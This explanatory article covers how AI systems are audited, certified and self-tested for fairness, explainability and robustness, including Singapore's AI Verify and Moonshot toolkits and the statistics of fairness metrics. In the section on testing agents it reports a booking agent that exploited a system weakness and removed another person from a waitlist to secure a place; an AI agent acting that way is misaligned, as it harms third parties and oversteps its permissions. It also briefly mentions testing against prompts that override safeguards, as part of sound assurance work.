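# Auditing and self-labelling toolkits for AI systems: how fairness, explainability and robustness can be verified

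## What auditing, certifying and labelling an AI system involve

Auditing, certifying and labelling give people evidence about an AI system that they cannot examine themselves. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a report. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a system or organisation meets the criteria. A label is a short public mark or an information card that summarises claims about a system. Developers use these tools to reassure customers, buyers to compare products, and regulators to check whether companies follow the law. Much of the evidence concerns fairness, explainability and robustness.

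Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications by scoring each CV against the vacancy and passing the best scorers to a recruiter. A hospital thinking of buying it would want to know three things that a sales demonstration will not show: whether the software rejects women more often than men, whether a rejected applicant can find out why, and whether an odd page layout can sharply lower a good candidate's score.

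People in the field do not agree on what to call the work of checking AI systems. In *Assessing AI*, a survey from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) found that people used "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and blamed this for mismatched expectations. Product testing has a more settled vocabulary, which two international standards bodies maintain jointly in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It covers products, services, people and organisations. Conformity assessment broadly means any demonstration that something meets stated requirements. In AI law, it means more narrowly the procedure by which a supplier shows that a product meets legal requirements.

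### From a claim to a mark

A mark on an AI product is part of a chain with six links: a claim, a criterion, evidence, an assessor, the published mark and a reader who relies on it. Suppose a vendor claims that its screening software is fair to women. Nobody can check that claim until someone replaces it with a criterion. A common criterion requires the selection rate for women, meaning the share who receive the favourable decision, to be at least 80% of the rate for the most selected group.

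The evidence might be last year's records, showing that the software put forward 600 of 2,000 male applicants (30%) and 540 of 2,000 female applicants (27%). Dividing 27 by 30 gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the threshold. An assessor, who may work for the vendor or an outside firm, reviews the figures and decides that they meet the criterion. The vendor then puts an "audited for bias" badge on its website, where the hospital's purchasing manager sees it.

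The manager may well take the badge to mean that the software will treat the hospital's applicants fairly. The assessor established only that, among last year's applicants at whichever employers supplied the records, men and women got through at similar rates. The figures do not cover age, disability or the version the vendor releases next month. ISO/IEC call what a statement covers its "scope of attestation", and add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

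The criterion needs to be set before anyone sees the results. ISO/IEC include this in their definition of an audit, and Bogen recommends that evaluators decide in advance which results would worry them. Choosing later is tempting because there are so many measures to choose from. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a free IBM toolkit with more than 71 measures of bias, and a vendor who computes them all can probably find a few that make the product look good. A fixed criterion gives a clear result that people can act on, but it leaves out any harm its writers did not foresee. Bogen therefore warns against pursuing narrow tests at the expense of broader inquiry.

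Evidence comes from technical tests and process checks. A technical test is a computation on a model's inputs and outputs that yields a number, such as the 0.90 above. A process check establishes that a document or procedure exists, such as a risk assessment carried out by the vendor before release. A vendor can pass the process check and still sell software that treats applicants unfairly. Technical tests examine behaviour directly, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they care about. Evidence also becomes outdated. ISO/IEC call repeating the checks to keep a statement valid "surveillance", and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw a statement.

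### Who does what

For the screening software, the work divides up as follows.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (first-party) | The vendor, or an employer using the software | Computes selection rates, fills in a checklist | Usually an internal report |
| Self-certification | The same company | States in public that its own system meets the criteria | A declaration or a self-awarded label |
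| Independent assessment (third-party) | An outside body with no stake in the software | Tests the software or inspects records | An audit report |
| Certification | An outside certifier | Decides whether the vendor or product meets the criteria | A certificate, often with a mark |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Examines the certifier and leaves the software alone | Formal recognition that the certifier is competent for a defined scope |

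A check can be done by an outsider without being independent. ISO/IEC classify a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control as first-party. A third party must be free of that control and have no interest as a user, but the definition does not mention fees, so a firm paid by the vendor can qualify. The hospital could also run its own check before buying, which ISO/IEC call second-party because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and asks who chooses the systems to examine, who sets the questions and who decides whether to publish the findings.

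A large advantage of self-assessment is that the vendor's engineers can read the code, look at the training data and fix the problems they find. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Auditing large language models* (2023) adds that managers may ignore internal recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors are under less pressure to protect the business, but they often cannot see as much of the system.

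An independent assessment can produce a list of recommended fixes instead of a mark showing buyers that a system has passed. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several providers and developers of AI recruitment tools with their consent. The ICO (2024) made almost 300 recommendations, including that the companies should collect less personal information and explain to candidates how the tool would use it. The companies accepted all of the recommendations, in full or in part.

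Workday, a large seller of personnel and finance software, provides an example of both certification and accreditation. Workday (2025) announced that Schellman, an assessment firm, had certified its AI governance programme to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO publishes the standard but leaves certification to external bodies, according to its *Conformity assessment* web page. Schellman in turn needed accreditation, in which another body vouches for the certifier. Schellman (2024) had announced its accreditation by ANAB, a US accreditation body. ANAB had opened its programme for ISO 42001 certifiers in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*.

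Workday's press release calls its certificate an "accreditation", but in the standard vocabulary Schellman holds the accreditation and Workday holds a certificate. The slip could mislead a buyer, because an accredited company is one that has been found competent to judge others. Accreditation matters because a certificate is worth little if nobody has checked the certifier. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, that their quality was hard to establish, and that no organisation with British national accreditation issued any of them.

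### Fairness, explainability and robustness

A fair system does not disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Bellamy and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which requires similar treatment or outcomes across groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment or outcomes for similar people.

Treating equally qualified people alike can conflict with selecting groups at equal rates. Suppose a vacancy requires a driving licence, which 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants hold. If the software shortlists every licence holder, it treats people with the same qualification alike but selects women at two-thirds the rate of men. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject some men with licences or accept some women without them. Which outcome is fairer depends on whether the job really needs a driver and why fewer women hold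 a licence, and calculation can't settle either question. Bellamy and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no system can satisfy all of them at once. A vendor that claims its system is fair has therefore chosen a definition, even if it doesn't say which.

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its results. An explanation may cover one decision, such as why the software ranked an applicant fortieth, or the system's behaviour in general.

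Explainability has many definitions because explanations have different audiences. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against her and whether they were true. An engineer looking for a fault may want the weight of every input, which would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Verma and colleagues quote European ethics guidelines from 2019 that call for explanations adapted to whoever receives them, but the EU's AI Act prescribes no particular technique or test for explainability in audits. Verma and colleagues also distinguish explainability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from auditability, which is whether the system can be independently checked. The screening software could be auditable without being explainable, because an assessor with good records can compute selection rates without knowing why any one applicant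 failed.

Robustness means a system keeps working properly when its inputs differ from those its developers expected. The difference can be accidental, as when a CV has an unusual layout, or deliberate, as when an applicant adds hidden text to raise their score.

People disagree less about the purpose of robustness, but an assessor still has to state which changes to the input count and how large they may be. *Auditing large language models* mentions one variant, group robustness, which compares a model's performance across sub-populations and so overlaps with fairness.

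### Checking the model, the application or the organisation

A certificate for Workday's governance programme and a fairness test on a shortlist assess different things. *Auditing large language models*, which covers the text-producing systems behind chatbots, proposes separate audits at three levels, and these levels suit hiring software well. Suppose the vendor builds its product on a language model licensed from another company. A model audit examines that model's abilities and weaknesses before anyone adapts it. An application audit examines how the finished screening product, including its scoring instructions and filters, handles real vacancies. A governance audit examines who in the organisation answers for failures, what the developers document and how they manage risk.

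Selection rates can be measured only at the application level, because a general-purpose model has no shortlist. A governance audit cannot provide them either, and *Auditing large language models* concludes that model and application audits are the better tools against discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, the job applicants' complaint is about outcomes, which a certificate for the company's governance does not address. According to *Pramana* (2026), a US court treated Workday as an "agent" of the employers that use its software and conditionally allowed a nationwide age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. That ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

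Governance audits are still useful. Researchers found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the providers quickly improved the systems after the findings were published. *Auditing large language models* treats the speed of these improvements as a sign of inadequate risk management. A governance audit of the providers might have caught this weakness earlier.

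Even an audit of the finished application can be too narrow if it covers only the software. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, from September 2017 to September 2022. An analyst there turns an employer's wishes into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, picks a shortlist from the results and sends it to the employer. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. For mid-salary jobs, however, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 of the reference group's, just under the 80% benchmark. The pipeline contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A test of the platform's ranking would have missed this absence, because it would have covered only candidates already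 in the pipeline.

Galdón-Clavell could not trace the disparities to a single cause. The analysts keep no record of why they choose a keyword or drop a candidate, and TalentClue's vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the agency or the auditor. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so the ratios may partly reflect differences between applicants. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at only one of those years would have reached a different conclusion. The funding terms limited the audit to bias and fairness, which is the kind of restriction that Bogen's questions about independence reveal.

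### Origins

Free software for testing AI systems came before public labels. Researchers had already released a few libraries for detecting bias, including FairML and FairTest, when IBM published AI Fairness 360 in 2018, which combined measures of bias with nine algorithms for reducing it. Microsoft Research started a similar library, Fairlearn, which is now maintained by a community of contributors, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). These libraries produce measurements, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) observes that users must assemble an audit from them themselves. The idea of a public label came from government. In February 2020 the European Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for AI applications outside its planned high-risk category. Companies could choose whether to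 join, but the requirements would bind any company that used the label. In May 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a toolkit of technical tests and process checks that companies run on their own systems. At the launch, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information stated in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that the toolkit set no ethical standards and did not guarantee that a tested system would be free of risk or bias.

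## How self-testing toolkits work, from model file to report

A self-testing toolkit is software that a company runs on its own AI system to measure how the system behaves and to record how staff manage it. Singapore's AI Verify covers every step from model file to report. It consists of a testing framework, which lists principles and checks, and a toolkit, which runs the tests and collects the answers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), maintains both. The toolkit's code has been public since June 2023.

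### Supplying the model and the data

Suppose the CV-screening vendor from the previous section sells a conventional model that sorts applicants into "shortlist" and "reject". The vendor downloads the toolkit and runs it on its own computers, so neither the model nor the applicants' records leave the company. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes a workflow in which the user first picks a report template or designs a report, then provides only the files and settings that the report needs.

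For a standard report on such a model, the vendor supplies the model file, a table of test applicants, the true outcome for each applicant and the names of the columns that hold protected attributes. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*, the toolkit accepts files from six common machine-learning libraries. It can also query a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

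The true outcomes are the hardest item to get right. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but nobody knows how a rejected job applicant would have performed. The vendor may have to use past recruiters' decisions instead. If those recruiters favoured men, a model that copies them perfectly will show no errors for either sex, so a test that compares error rates will not detect the bias.

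### What the software computes

AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes the technical tests as black-box, meaning the software feeds inputs to the model and examines the outputs without looking at the model's code.

The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups. The feature list includes eight measures, such as the false discovery rate, which is the share of people the model puts in a class who do not belong there. A guided series of questions helps the user choose among the measures.

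For explainability, the standard test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Users can also plot how the average prediction changes with a single input, such as years of experience.

The robustness test measures accuracy on the original data, alters the data and measures accuracy again. For tables, the toolkit uses a boundary attack, which looks for small edits to a row that change the model's answer. For images, it applies corruptions such as blur.

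These methods existed before AI Verify. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists four open-source libraries that the toolkit packages, which anyone can also use separately.

| Library | Property | What the user supplies | What it computes | What else it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Fairness | Data or predictions, with each person's group | Differences between groups and between similar individuals | Methods for reducing bias |
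| Fairlearn | Fairness | Predictions, true outcomes, groups | Selection rates and errors by group | Methods for reducing bias |
| SHAP | Explainability | A model and data | Each input's contribution to a prediction | Charts of the contributions |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Robustness | A model and test inputs | Altered inputs that cause errors | Defences against attacks |

The two fairness libraries overlap considerably. MinnaLearn's course text *Tools for evaluating fairness in your AI model* lists reweighing, which makes some training examples count more than others, as one of AI Fairness 360's methods for reducing bias. SHAP works without true outcomes, so it can show that a model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode but not whether the resulting decisions are good. AI Verify's feature list has no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, although a related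 library, *AI Explainability 360*, includes one.

AI Verify adds a common interface, report templates and the process checks. Users still need judgement, because a library will compute any measure they request, including one that makes no sense for the decision at hand. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, the 2022 study mentioned earlier, drew on a survey and on interviews in which practitioners thought aloud while working with fairness libraries. It concluded that the toolkits should do more to help people use them effectively and responsibly.

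### Process checks for eleven principles

Technical tests cover a small part of the framework, and the company fills in a checklist for the rest. Each item in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives a target outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence that would show the company followed the process. Staff answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

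The 2022 version had checks for eight principles. The May 2025 update has checks for eleven and covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. AI Verify Foundation's web page of the same name and the full document give different numbers of checks.

| Principle | Checks on the web page | Checks in the full document | Includes a technical test? |
|---|---|---|---|
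| Transparency | 15 | 13 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | 2 | For traditional AI |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 12 | No |
| Safety | 17 | 17 | For generative AI |
| Security | 14 | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | 10 | For both |
| Fairness | 6 | 11 | For both |
| Data governance | 4 | 6 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | 16 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | 2 | No |
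| Total | 106 | 112 | |

The web page lists one check for explainability, six for fairness and ten for robustness, which matches the number of items in the document that apply to generative AI. This is probably because the page accompanies a software version of the checklist built only for generative systems. Two explainability checks, ten fairness checks and nine robustness checks would apply to the vendor's conventional model.

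The checks dropped for generative AI are important. A company testing a chatbot does not have to show how it chose its fairness measures, which attributes it treats as sensitive or whether it consulted the communities affected. The one remaining explainability check requires a document setting out the reasons, risks and trade-offs behind the choice of model, which a company could produce even if nobody can explain the chatbot's answers.

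### Reading a finished report

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is 71 pages long and describes a fictional company's model for predicting whether a loan applicant will default. According to the summary, three out of three technical tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished them. Of the 85 process checks in that version, the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. It had therefore done just over half of what it considered relevant.

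The robustness result is poor. Accuracy falls from 50% on the original data to 26% after the software alters it. The report describes the drop as large, warns that the model may not be robust and suggests adding noise to the training data. It does not fail the model or comment on the original 50%, which random guessing would match if half of the applicants defaulted.

The fairness result looks much better. The false discovery rate differs between the two gender groups by 4 percentage points for one prediction and 1 point for the other. According to the report, no action is needed if the company considers the gap negligible and acceptable. But the company selected only gender for this test. The explainability chart a few pages earlier shows that the model also uses race and age, and the report has no fairness figures for either. A customer who sees only a summary would miss this omission,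 though a careful reader of the full report could spot it by comparing the two charts.

The company also gave no reason for lacking the explainability document. The report records this and continues. This record helps an internal compliance team find gaps, but it is less useful to outsiders because the company decides whether they see the report.

### What the toolkit leaves to the company

AI Verify has no pass or fail because it sets no ethical standards, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*. The framework has a place for thresholds, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that the first version left it empty because AI systems and testing methods were changing so fast. IMDA hoped to collect suitable values as more companies used the toolkit. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* explains that, in the meantime, businesses set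 their own benchmarks and show that their systems perform as claimed.

There is good reason for this, since a four-point gap might be trivial in a film recommender and serious in a lending model, and a single national threshold would be wrong for one of them. But the company can then decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the result. Fixing the criterion in advance is meant to prevent this.

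The choice of test data matters even more. The vendor could test its software on tidy CVs from graduates of local universities and get excellent figures. The figures would be correct, but they wouldn't show that real applicants are more varied. The vendor can also run the tests elsewhere and upload the results. The toolkit then builds the report without receiving the model, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Getting Started*. This is convenient for a company with a large or secret model, but readers have to trust the company about which model it tested and on what data.

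A newer tool, the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, deals with part of this problem. Two research institutes in Luxembourg developed it, and it came out on 10 June 2026. Instead of following a fixed list of principles, an organisation picks tests, controls and datasets from a catalogue to suit its own legal requirements. The tool then builds a testing environment with a dashboard and a report generator. University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026) also promises tamper-proof evidence for auditors. If that works, a company could not secretly edit a bad result afterwards, though it could still choose easy data at the start. This source is a press release by one of the tool's makers and gives no test results, so it is too early to judge how well the Configurator works.

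### Testing chatbots

The original toolkit could not test generative AI, because a chatbot can answer the same question correctly in many ways. Its tests compare each prediction with the true answer, so they only work on models that output a number or choose from a fixed set of answers.

The Foundation therefore built a second open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot. In AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects an application through its API, chooses a risk such as data disclosure and runs a benchmark, a standard set of prompts with a way of scoring the replies. Moonshot also supports red teaming, in which people or other models try to make the application misbehave.

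IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on which tests to run on applications built on large language models (LLMs). It covers five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override the application's safeguards. Earlier versions covered all of these except biased decisions.

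The guide starts with output testing, which checks the application's replies without examining its internal parts. If the replies are unacceptable, component testing examines parts such as the filter that screens incoming questions or the step that retrieves documents. IMDA recommends two output tests for bias. If our vendor rebuilt its CV screener on a language model, a parity test would compare results across groups of applicants, and a perturbation test would change one attribute on a CV, such as the applicant's sex, and check whether the recommendation changed.

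IMDA suggests ready-made benchmarks for several of the risks but none for biased decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness. It also rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to set its own threshold. Organisations do this in the first step of the process, before running any test, which is a clear improvement on the sample report.

### Trying it on real applications

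Much of the Starter Kit's advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist firms tested the generative AI applications of 17 organisations. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The rules required an outside tester, so these were not self-tests, but they show the difficulties that anyone testing such a system faces.

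Most of the organisations worried about inaccurate or unstable answers, and far fewer prioritised unfair bias. Explainability was not on the list of risks, and the nearest item, inadequate transparency towards users, came last.

The tests varied a great deal, even those with the same name. To test robustness, PwC repeatedly gave the same inputs to an email generator at the bank Standard Chartered and measured how similar the drafts were. For the same purpose, Resaro introduced errors and missing values into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant. Both tests are reasonable, but a buyer can't use a good score on one to predict how a system would do on the other. The one tool for screening job candidates, from MIND Interview, had a more familiar test, which measured impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined.

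Thirteen of the 17 reported difficulty finding suitable test data, which was the most common problem. Historical records often did not exist or needed experts to label them. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used only a few hundred test cases.

A few hundred cases can reveal common failures but will usually miss rare ones. If an application fails on a proportion *p* of prompts, and the prompts are independent and typical of real use, the number needed to see at least one failure with probability *c* is:

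n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With 300 prompts, a tester has a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts, but only a 3% chance if it occurs once in 10,000. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The calculation used for the figures above gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the tester would miss the failure more than a third of the time. This correction strengthens the article's point that random prompts are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so testers should deliberately construct unusual cases.

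To grade the replies, testers used language models for 13 or 14 of the applications and human reviewers for about as many (the report's text and table swap the two figures). A model is cheap and its grading is not affected by fatigue, but its grades depend heavily on its instructions. The pilot's report gives the example of scoring how completely a summary covers its source. A standard instruction may treat every fact as equally important, but a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps may be useless whatever else it includes. Most of the testers had people check a sample of the model's grades.

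Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up, shows how to rely less on such judges. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final summary with an expert's version. It then added two checks that ordinary code could do. One checked the facts that the model had extracted from the reports, and the other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation should follow. These checks also helped to locate faults, by showing whether the model had misread a report or made the wrong recommendation from correct facts.

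The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17. The latest group included a hiring agent from impress.ai and the job-matching system of the recruitment site Jobstreet.

Companies in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) publish a case study, but the test results stay confidential to each company and its tester, and the sandbox offers no certification. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to join and to examine their weak points, but it also means the public can learn how a firm tested Jobstreet's matching system but not how well it performed. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," Martin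 Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS remarked on AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* web page. Saerbeck found it harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

### Testing agents

Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, need another kind of test because they can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success.

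On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a second Starter Kit, for agents, prepared with more than 20 companies that deploy or test them. Testers using the kit examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also check that the safeguards work. On the same day, IMDA named the first five testing firms accredited under a new programme.

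All of this depends on detailed records of what the agent did between receiving the task and finishing it, and those records are not always available. In the 2025 pilot, the testers of four of the 17 applications complained that they could not trace what happened inside the application, even though only three of the 17 used a language model to direct an agent's work.

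## Testing fairness: metrics, their conflicts and sample sizes

A fairness test compares how a system treats different groups of people. Toolkits such as AI Verify leave the user to choose the comparison, and that choice can determine the result. Six measures, all calculated from a few counts, cover most of what auditors report.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the CV-screening software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues) uses these numbers to explain selection rates and impact ratios. The other measures require knowing which applicants were qualified. Suppose that a panel of experts reads all 200 CVs and judges 50 men and 40 women qualified, and that the software advanced 40 of those men and 32 of those women.

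| Rate | How to compute it | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Advanced ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% | Impact ratio 0.80; demographic parity difference 10 points |
| True positive rate | Qualified and advanced ÷ all qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% | Equal opportunity holds |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Unqualified but advanced ÷ all unqualified | 10/50 = 20% | 8/60 = 13.3% | Equalised odds fails |
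| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Qualified and advanced ÷ all advanced | 40/50 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% | Predictive parity holds |

In symbols, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the software advances an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant is qualified, and A the applicant's group. Each criterion requires a probability to be the same in every group:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A)
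- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) and also P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A)
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A)

The same shortlist therefore meets two of these criteria and fails the other two. Qualified men and women are equally likely to advance, but unqualified men are more likely to advance than unqualified women. The false discovery rate in AI Verify's sample report is 1 − PPV, so the report's fictional lender tested only predictive parity.

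### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for an impact ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8. It comes from guidelines on employee selection that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the text in EEOC (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above four-fifths. The text does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8, the ratio in the example. Selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.82.

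A difference too small to fail the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. An employer can also defend a procedure that fails the rule by validating it, which means showing that it measures something the job requires. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

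People often mistake the ratio for a difference. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap between selection rates. If software advances 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is 0.05 but the impact ratio is 0.5. The software would pass the test described in the paper but badly fail the actual rule.

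The rule's legal footing weakened in 2026. On 9 June the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent, pushes employers to take race into account to avoid those outcomes. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then issued an interim rule removing the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. However, the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The calculation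 is also useful to buyers, who may want to know about a large gap even if no regulator will act on it.

### How little 200 applicants can settle

The 200 applicants are a sample of everyone the software will ever assess, and another 200 would have given slightly different numbers. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample:

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07

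The 95% confidence interval for the gap is the observed 10 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −4 to +24 points. The data are therefore compatible both with software that slightly favours women and with software that advances men at a far higher rate. The corresponding interval for the impact ratio is 0.59 to 1.09.

Simply comparing the ratio of selection rates with 0.8 is therefore unreliable with 100 applicants of each sex. Software that advances 45% of both men and women in the long run would still fail the four-fifths rule by chance about 15% of the time. Software with a true ratio of 0.7, advancing 50% of men and 35% of women, would pass about 22% of the time.

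Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For two groups of equal size and a gap in selection rates, it becomes:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (gap − tolerance)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates the auditor expects, and the tolerance is the largest gap the auditor will accept. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. The table applies the formula, or its equivalent for ratios, to several questions about the screening software.

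| What the auditor wants to show | True rates | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates differ at all | 50% and 40% | 385 |
| Selection rates differ by more than 5 points | 50% and 40% | 1,540 |
| The impact ratio is above 0.8 | 50% and 45% | 1,260 |
| True positive rates differ at all | 80% and 70% | 660 |

With 385 men and 385 women, the fair software above would fail the four-fifths rule less than 1% of the time, and the unfair software would pass about 6% of the time. This sample size is a reasonable minimum for a first check at these selection rates. The vendor in the opening section had a larger sample, with 2,000 applicants of each sex, and a ratio of 0.90. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.82 to 0.99, so the software passes the four-fifths rule with some confidence, but it probably favours men slightly.

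Sample sizes are larger in the last row of the table than in the first because only qualified applicants count towards a true positive rate. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that testing for a gap in true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as testing demographic parity. Someone must also establish who was qualified, which may cost more than collecting the extra CVs.

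A large total sample helps little if one group is small. With 10,000 men and 100 women, the margin of error on the gap would shrink only from 14 points to 10, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the women. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures an audit's size by the minimum number of people from each group.

Under the usual test, software is presumed fair unless there is strong evidence against it, so a vendor with very little data will nearly always pass. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits might reverse this presumption and require the company to show that the gap between groups is smaller than the tolerance. This takes about 390 people per group if the tolerance is 10 points and the software treats both sexes identically. Certifiers should also require this proof, because a certificate is a claim that the product is fair, and a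 lack of evidence against the product doesn't establish that.

### Why the metrics conflict

When groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are actually qualified, no realistic system can meet all the criteria in the first table. The conflict is mathematical, so more data cannot resolve it.

The proof takes a few lines. Among N applicants from one group, let p be the base rate and let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects. The number of qualified applicants who advance is then:

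TP = N × p × (1 − FNR)

By definition, PPV is the qualified share of everyone who advances, or TP/(TP + FP), where FP is the number of unqualified applicants who advance. Rearranging gives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The group has N × (1 − p) unqualified applicants, and dividing FP by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so if p differs, FPR must differ too, unless the software never advances an unqualified applicant, in which case both false positive rates are zero.

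Suppose 50% of the men and 25% of the women are qualified, and the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for men and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 6.7% for women. Among 100 men, the software advances 40 of the 50 qualified applicants and 10 of the 50 unqualified ones. Among 100 women, it advances 20 of the 25 qualified applicants and 5 of the 75 unqualified ones.

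The vendor could raise the women's false positive rate to 20% by shortlisting 15 unqualified women instead of 5. But then only 20 of the 35 women on the shortlist, or 57%, would be qualified, compared with 80% of the men. Recruiters would soon notice that shortlisted women did worse at interview, and might start to discount them all, including those who were qualified.

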